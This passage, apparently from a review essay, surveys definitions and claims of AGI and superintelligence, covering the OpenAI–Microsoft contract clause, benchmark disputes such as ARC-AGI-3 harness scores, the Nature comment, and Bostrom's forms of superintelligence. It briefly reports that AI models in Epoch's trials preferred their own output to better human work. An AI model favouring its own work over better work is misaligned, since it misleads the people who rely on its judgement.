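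In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

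The score was 82% even though no task was up to standard, because the average gives credit for partly finished work. A report with good data that misses the main conclusion can get most of the marks and still be unfit to publish. Someone on the staff then has to find and fix the missing part, which may take nearly as long as writing the report. Epoch is a single research organisation with demanding work, so its results are weak evidence of how models would do in a typical office. They are better evidence that benchmark scores can hide large differences in usefulness.

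### When AGI was a term in a contract

For several years, a definition of AGI had legal and financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got the right to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose that right if OpenAI achieved AGI.

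The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is almost the same as the charter's but refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". If OpenAI had built a patchwork AGI, lawyers could have argued over whether a network of agents counted as a single system.

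Jin (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that some Microsoft executives objected to the clause from the start because they thought it arbitrary and unenforceable, but that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most valuable work. At the time, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

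The profit test makes sense as a commercial safeguard, because it would have stopped OpenAI from announcing AGI and cutting off its investors before it could pay them. But it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed a few blockbuster drugs could earn $100 billion and still be unable to book a flight. If five companies built equally good AGIs, competition could keep prices so low that none of them earned much. The words "ability to generate" would also have caused trouble, since the two companies would have had to agree on a forecast of future profits.

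Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune says Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare it too early. The two companies then revised their agreement, and under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies disclosed neither the panel's criteria nor its members. Experts who disagree about what AGI means could easily disagree about whether OpenAI had built it.

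In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison also quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced another revision, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
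| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Under the October terms, this gave OpenAI a strong reason to want the panel to verify AGI early, and Microsoft a strong reason to want the opposite. The April announcements describe the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and do not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That is the most natural reading, although the announcements do not explicitly cancel the definition or the panel, and do not explain the research rights.

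Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared in September 2026 that AGI was here. By then, the claim no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The Musk trial did not produce a legal ruling on what AGI means before the clause was dropped. The Information reported that AGI was always in the background of the trial but that the lawyers hardly discussed it directly. The judge told the jury that the case was about broken promises, not a technical one.

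The history shows how hard the charter's definition is to enforce. The companies added a sum of money, then a panel, and finally tied the payments to a date instead of to AGI. OpenAI has also moved away from the term "AGI" in its public statements. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April put less emphasis on AGI than the 2018 charter did, although OpenAI still expects in them to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety.

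### Most of which work?

Even with honest judges and no money at stake, "most economically valuable work" is hard to measure. For example, the freelance projects had a median price of $200 but an average of $633, because a few were very expensive. An AI that could do only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50%, even though those projects account for at most about a sixth of the total price.

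Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure *autoflation*, the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set. Suppose nine projects cost $100 each and a tenth costs $9,100. If AI can do the nine small ones for $1 each, it has automated 90% of the projects but lowered the total cost by only 8.9%, from $10,000 to $9,109. It can do "most" of the work if one counts projects, but not if one measures the reduction in cost.

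Other researchers reject sampling the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's effects are very uneven, so a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where the best models are most valuable. Their 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omit government and real estate. This focus is reasonable for companies deciding which model to buy, but a model could get a perfect score on GDPx without being able to do most economically valuable work, because most people work in other fields.

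Work also changes in response to AI. Imagine an economy in which people spend 60 hours on paperwork for every 40 they spend on care. An AI that learns to do all the paperwork can do 60% of the work, so it might qualify as AGI. Businesses then automate the paperwork, and everyone moves into care. If researchers measure the AI against the work people do now, it scores zero, although it is as capable as before. Measuring work by its value instead of hours doesn't solve the problem, because automated paperwork would become cheap and make up a smaller share of spending.

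The AI safety leaders' survey avoided this by specifying jobs in the 2025 economy. A fixed list is much easier to test against, but it becomes a worse guide to generality as it ages. Tractors, washing machines and telephones took over much of the work that people did in 1900, and nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. The charter's autonomy requirement excludes a tractor with a driver, but not a large collection of specialised robots.

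### Ability and adoption

Work-based standards for AGI also differ on whether AI must be *able* to do the work or must actually be doing it. Nilsson's test, the charter and the Marcus–Brundage bet all concern ability, but Aguilera Briones treats it as undecided whether AI meets the economic definition until there is evidence that AI is replacing labour.

Hong and colleagues observe that AI keeps passing benchmarks while its effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly. This is partly because the benchmarks exaggerate ability. Developers sometimes train for them, and test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. But even a fully capable system would take time to spread, because companies would have to reorganise, regulators might require a human signature, and some customers would refuse to deal with a machine.

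Price also matters, because a model that can do a job but costs more than the person who does it now passes a test of ability without changing the labour market. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2. The survey definitions account for price by limiting what the machines may cost.

Ability is a better basis for defining AGI than adoption, because under a definition based on adoption, a change in the law or in electricity prices could turn a system into an AGI overnight. Adoption is still a useful check on tests of ability. If models passed every test of office work but companies still had to employ people to correct the output years later, the tests would probably have missed something important.

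### Does physical work count?

Nilsson's list of jobs includes physical ones, and the charter's definition doesn't exclude them. Most later tests leave them out. Ng considers only what a remote worker could do, and says this matches the popular idea of AGI as a system that can do most or all knowledge work. Mazeika and colleagues limit their index to remote projects.

Marcus and Brundage say they left out tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. These are good reasons for limiting a bet, but they have nothing to do with whether physical work requires general intelligence.

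The argument from paralysis supports leaving physical skills out of a definition based on mental abilities. It doesn't support leaving them out of a definition based on work, because a paralysed roofer is as intelligent as before but can't do the job. If the definition is based on economic output, there is no obvious reason to exclude the output of roofers, nurses and cooks.

Someone could reply that the robot's body is a separate product, and that an AI which could control a good enough body should get credit for the job. This is sensible, but it requires testing the AI on physical tasks, perhaps in simulation or with a robot that a skilled human can already operate by remote control. If the human can cook a meal with the robot and the AI can't, the AI's failure can't be blamed on the hardware.

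## Has AGI already arrived?

Some researchers and company leaders say that AGI already exists. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which presented OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. According to Krakauer, they showed that the model could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. A researcher at OpenAI later said that models like o1, which reasons at length before answering, had achieved AGI. *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) describes both claims as minority views.

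Whether an "incomplete" AGI counts as AGI depends on the kind of definition. Some definitions, such as that of Morris and colleagues, have stages, and GPT-4 could be at an early one. Under a definition with a single threshold, an incomplete AGI is not yet AGI.

Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further in an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They pointed out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A language model learns one task, as a chess engine does, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the language model's task, predicting the next word, is special. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability, because people can ask it for anything they can put into words.

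Musser notes that humans can reason without language, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

His argument for generality is good, but it doesn't cover level of performance. Someone who thinks AGI only has to be general can date it to 2023 or earlier, but if AGI must also perform at a human level, showing that it has arrived takes more evidence.

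### The case in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, tried to supply that evidence in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and concluded that current language models meet it.

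According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, much of their argument is that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or has mastered every task, so they think it unfair to demand this of a machine.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans as human. The middle tier requires expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the best models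 have reached the lower two tiers, and that few humans reach the top one.

They also answer a list of objections. The philosophy news site Daily Nous and its readers quote several of these in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* To the objection that models need far more data than children, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked a question. To the objection that models lack a body, they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

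The chess example works only if intelligence is skill, which is the point in dispute. Chollet would say that the player who needed one year showed more intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a different problem in a comment on the Daily Nous report. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that some of those things involve moving and acting in the world, Chen and colleagues call the objection an "anthropocentric bias". Their argument would be stronger if they had excluded physical tasks from the definition at the start, as Morris and colleagues did.

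### Replies to the comment

*Nature* published several replies. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote one of them, and in a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with flexibility in the real world. Companies can train models for a benchmark, and judges in a Turing test can be gullible.

Their most interesting evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. A benchmark that scored only the final ratings would not have shown this difference.

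They also argue that recent mathematical results by AI come mainly from searching quickly and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems were merely obscure. That is harder to maintain after September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The limit had stood at 246 for over a decade until mathematicians lowered it to 240 shortly before the announcement.

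Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Chen and colleagues have weakened a definition of AGI that was stable for many years. The history doesn't really support this. Gubrud's 1997 definition was largely about replacing human workers, while the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book was about learning and self-understanding. People who now define AGI by economic work are closer to the first published use of the term than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest.

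Others objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing under the Daily Nous report, gave a classic counterexample. A big enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

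Maudlin accepts that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but he says language models now prove that an unintelligent system of practical size can give good answers. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The table does show that good behaviour doesn't *guarantee* intelligence. But a machine that could do everyone's job by looking up the answers would still put them out of work, so the example matters much less to anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do.

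In *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain language models' behaviour without intelligence, because we know engineers built them to predict text by statistical optimisation. He says that establishing AGI would take evidence that the known mechanism can't fully explain what the system does. But no computer could meet that standard, because its hardware and software always explain its behaviour in full. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would imply that people aren't intelligent either.

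The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) takes a milder view. It points out that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were equivalent, though many people use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so the answer to their title's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Astra and "the AGI era"

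OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing before the launch, but also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman suggested that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he went further and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

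Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and promised 400,000 more of the chips used to train such models, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reported.

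Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, obviously has a stake in claiming that AGI has arrived, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word, though it doesn't make him wrong. His changing standards are a bigger problem. In 2024 he said that AI might pass nearly every exam designed for humans within five years, and treated that as AGI, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴绛枫, 2026). In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. He had in mind something like a briefly popular app, and put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

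*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a report by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found no definition, test or threshold in the September statements by Huang and OpenAI's president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", which makes it even less clear what the company's president was announcing.

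In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, examined OpenAI's own definitions of AGI. What counts as "economically valuable work", the charter's phrase, depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and it gives little weight to things like care or ethical judgement. "Generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools. She doesn't believe Astra is an AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it against. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra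 isn't an AGI either, so her argument only supports the conclusion that nobody knows.

Goertzel's objection, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is about the model itself. At the other extreme, the consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the first of its four stages of AGI was here, in which a system works within one specific domain under close supervision. That may describe Astra fairly, but "AGI" is a strange name for a system limited to one domain.

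### What Astra's scores show

A better approach is to pick published definitions and check Astra against each. The AGI Society did this a week after the launch, comparing the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed from the Turing test onward. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for.

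Most of Astra's scores came from OpenAI, its maker. The table shows the main scores reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, alongside those of the company's previous leading model and a rival model from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | – |
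| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

It is reasonable to conclude that Astra is superhuman at mathematics, since hardly anybody could solve most of the FrontierMath problems. Astra may also be worse than an office worker at office work, but its 41.4% score doesn't establish this, since a percentage is little help in comparing Astra with people unless people have done the same tasks. The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 72.6% of them.

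The comparison with Fable 5.1 complicates the claim that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. In OpenAI's own figures, Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 to Astra's 61.2 on the broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If a wide range of high scores is enough for AGI, Fable 5.1 has about as good a claim as Astra.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, archived copies show that OpenAI also changed five of the figures after publication. For example, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

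OpenAI announced a major result about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of the AGI claims. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against adding up the abilities of several systems and attributing the total to one.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a provider adapter.

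The difference is what the model can remember during a game. Before each action, Astra reasons privately about what the objects do and what it should try next. With the standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapter keeps Astra's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long ("compaction").

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised this problem five weeks before the launch. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

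Memory matters more than reasoning effort for Astra too. Users can adjust that effort, and even at the lowest setting the model scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness.

Critics concluded that the 99.9% belongs to the harness and not to the model. This is only partly right. The adapter contains no information about the games and, unlike the Duke University harness that helped Opus 4.6, no strategy for playing them. The same two settings also got GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, so most of the remaining improvement probably comes from Astra itself. (The comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games and Astra's score is for a more restricted set.)

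However, OpenAI made the jump look bigger than it was. Its launch table lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no note beside the 7.8% that Sol had used the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

The right score depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It also can't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. But the standard harness is an unfair test of whether Astra can learn as a person does, because it discards the model's reasoning after each move and leaves it only notes, while the human players could remember what they had been thinking.

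So it seems right to judge the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, as long as the harness contains no knowledge of the test and people have comparable help. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate tools for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

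With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the two sets of games are about equally hard, Astra outscored the average tester even with the standard harness.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. At those rates, the same money would have paid for over a thousand human attempts. Chollet's measure counts experience and not computing costs, so the expense doesn't count against Astra there, but it would matter to an employer.

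ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and says it is "not claiming" that Astra has reached this. That is consistent with its statement at the benchmark's launch in March that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and Astra might have trained on many similar games.

Other models soon achieved similar scores. By the end of November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably used adapters, since the same list gives Astra 99.95%. If a high score on ARC-AGI-3 were enough to show AGI, at least three companies would now have it.

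### Which definitions do the models meet?

The table applies the main definitions and tests to Astra and the models that followed it.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Do late-2026 models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, beyond those in training | Yes, and so did the models of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth, with expert performance in several fields | Yes, in their view, and so did models before Astra |
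| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning new games in as few actions as people | Yes, with an adapter, but ARC Prize doesn't consider this proof of AGI |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | At least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Unknown, because no agreed set of tasks exists |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 out of 100 on tests of ten human abilities | Unknown for Astra; GPT-5 scored 57 |
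| Legg and Hutter | A high average over all computable environments | Nobody can calculate it, and it has no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not: on freelance projects, Astra matched professionals about 21% of the time and Fable 5.2 41.3% |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten varied tasks | Undecided; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
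| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Several days of an unannounced remote job | Unknown |
| Einstein Test | Finding general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | Astra can't take it, because it has read modern physics |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Unknown, and Astra would need a robot |

The charter result weakens Brockman's claim most, because the charter is OpenAI's own. The freelance projects leave out all physical jobs, so a fuller sample of work would be unlikely to improve Astra's result. Epoch AI's November trial, which included Astra's successor, is also evidence against the claim.

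The list of ten tasks that Marcus cited in his reply to Huang favours him less clearly than it did in 2024. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is good evidence that it can learn a new video game, one of the tasks. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that it can translate proofs, another of the tasks, although Marcus's bet with Brundage requires 20 flawless translations. Brundage still needs AI to complete six more tasks, and at least one of those must be producing a prize-winning book, screenplay or scientific discovery.

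A few weeks of work could change several of the "unknown" entries. A company that wants to say its model is an AGI could start by paying independent testers to score it on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, or to run Ng's test on 50 randomly chosen jobs.

### People who think AGI is still ahead

The two best-known people who think AGI is close but not yet here both co-founded DeepMind. One of them, Demis Hassabis, said in October 2026 that he expected it within two or three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", Kanchwala reported. Hassabis expects an AGI to be as creative as the greatest scientists and artists, so he and Brockman could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

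Shane Legg uses two standards for AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A *minimal AGI* could do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A *full AGI* could do everything the human mind can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg had long given minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%.

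Legg's full AGI is close to what Hassabis calls AGI. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s, while Hassabis's forecast points to 2028 or 2029. Legg may have shortened his three-to-six-year estimate since then. If he hasn't, he and Hassabis disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Legg's disagreement with Chen and colleagues isn't mainly about the standard either. His minimal AGI has to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while theirs has to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which sounds at least as hard. Yet they said in February that language models had already met their standard. Nine months later, with much stronger models available, Legg still saw about a one-in-three chance that no AI would meet his before 2028.

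Chen and colleagues seem to treat failures differently from Legg. They add up successes and excuse mistakes, because people make mistakes too. Legg thinks a system that can prove theorems but can't do some ordinary mental task hasn't reached even the minimal level of AGI. Researchers could make progress on this disagreement by looking for such tasks, and Walsh has more or less bet on the outcome of that search. If a thorough search found none that the best models fail, Legg would have little reason to wait before saying AGI has arrived. If it found dozens, Chen and colleagues would have to explain why those failures don't count.

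## What would count as superintelligence?

Most researchers still use "superintelligence" in a sense close to Bostrom's 1997 definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This goes well beyond AGI, because a system could pass a demanding test of AGI and still be no better at physics or law than a good human specialist. However, an intellect can be "much smarter" in several ways, and people who want to build or ban superintelligence often mean different things by it.

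### Bostrom's three forms

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take. One is a *speed superintelligence*, which can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. A program that thought like a competent lawyer, but a thousand times as fast, would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. The outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind, so it might do better in a virtual world, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter.

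The EA Forum defines a *collective superintelligence* as many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies and academic fields are collective intelligences on a smaller scale. A collective improves by adding members or organising them better, and it does best when the work splits into parts that members can do simultaneously.

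The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the remaining form as at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to that of humans over other animals. A thousand dogs couldn't learn algebra in a thousand years, and a quality superintelligence might understand things just as far beyond people.

Each form suits different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed will find a fact online about ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately will be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom nevertheless expected that each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough collective of engineers could design a faster mind, and a fast mind could design a better one.

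### One mind or many?

It can be hard to tell whether a collective superintelligence is one mind or many. A data centre running a thousand copies of a model side by side looks like a collective. If a processor a thousand times as fast ran the same copies in turn, a moment each, it would do the same work but look more like one very fast mind. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can, because it can try different approaches at different times and has less communication overhead.

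A collective can also be much smarter than its members but much slower. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as fast as anyone else. But the company may have taken months or years to collectively work out the hiring, procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

People disagree about how much a collective gains from extra members. In the discussion under the summary, the commenter PhilGoetz used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One commenter who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments were fairly simple and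 won a Nobel Prize, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking almost flawless layers of different materials.

Both explanations fit the decline. If organisation is the bottleneck, AI agents that share everything they learn could achieve far more than the same number of scientists. But if the easy discoveries are gone, the agents will face the same hard problems as human scientists.

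### Better than ten thousand experts

Genewein and colleagues give the most specific definition of superintelligence. They define AGI as a system that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must also finish in about a tenth of the time, and do this for virtually all tasks people care about.

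A group of 20,000 experts puts in 200,000 years of work, and the ASI gets one year. Some tasks, such as writing a novel, don't benefit from a large group. For those, the ASI has to beat whatever size of group does best, which may be one person.

This leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system as good as a leading chemist, lawyer and translator would have broader expertise than any human, but it would fall short of ASI if it was no better than the experts in each field. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

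The definition specifies 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so without a fixed date the comparison would become harder to pass every year. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues think that experts with 2010 technology couldn't build one in ten years. The drawback is that a system could meet the definition without being far ahead of the people around it, who will have much better tools than the 2010 group, including other AI systems.

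Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans. For example, humans would be obsolete in chess if a grandmaster's advice no longer improved a chess program's play. This definition needs no fixed date, but it could set the bar much higher, because people may still find ways to improve an AI's work long after it has overtaken them. They rejected it mainly because it invites the misunderstanding that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had nothing to add to an ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to use it for things that people find worthwhile.

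The requirement to finish in a tenth of the time, if taken literally, is hard to meet for tasks that depend on physical processes. Genewein and colleagues themselves point out that the physical world runs in real time. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years whoever runs it, so an ASI would have to find the answer another way, or such trials would have to count among the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

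In parts of mathematics, AI may already be near this bar. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include the Navier–Stokes proof and faster methods for multiplying matrices. No group of 20,000 coordinated experts ever worked on either problem, so the comparison is only suggestive. ASI also requires more than excellence in one field, and the definition explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

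### What computers can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more computing power:

- They can take in and produce information very fast. Today's models can read several books in seconds.
- Developers can speed up their thinking with faster chips, or with more chips working in parallel.
- They can have far larger working memories than people.
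- They can move to a different computer, for example a more efficient one.
- Anyone with the files can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly. Identical copies can even pool the small adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers.

Copying may be the biggest difference from human life. As Gubrud noted in 1997, it saves educating each new worker for twenty years.

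In an older comparison, Bostrom noted that electronic components can be about ten million times as fast as neurons and can communicate about two million times as fast. These figures don't show how much faster a whole machine would think, because a program may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion.

Most of the six advantages help with speed or with running large collectives, but it is less clear that they lead to deeper understanding. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that slow communication has helped humans think well, because people can say very little compared with what their brains process and so have to build compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can exchange everything might never need such ideas. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to pick up many human ideas from text, though they don't know whether that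 is enough.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at once.

The most predictable route is to keep scaling up. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If this lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten billion times. It is uncertain how much this would increase ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold growth produces only one step a year.

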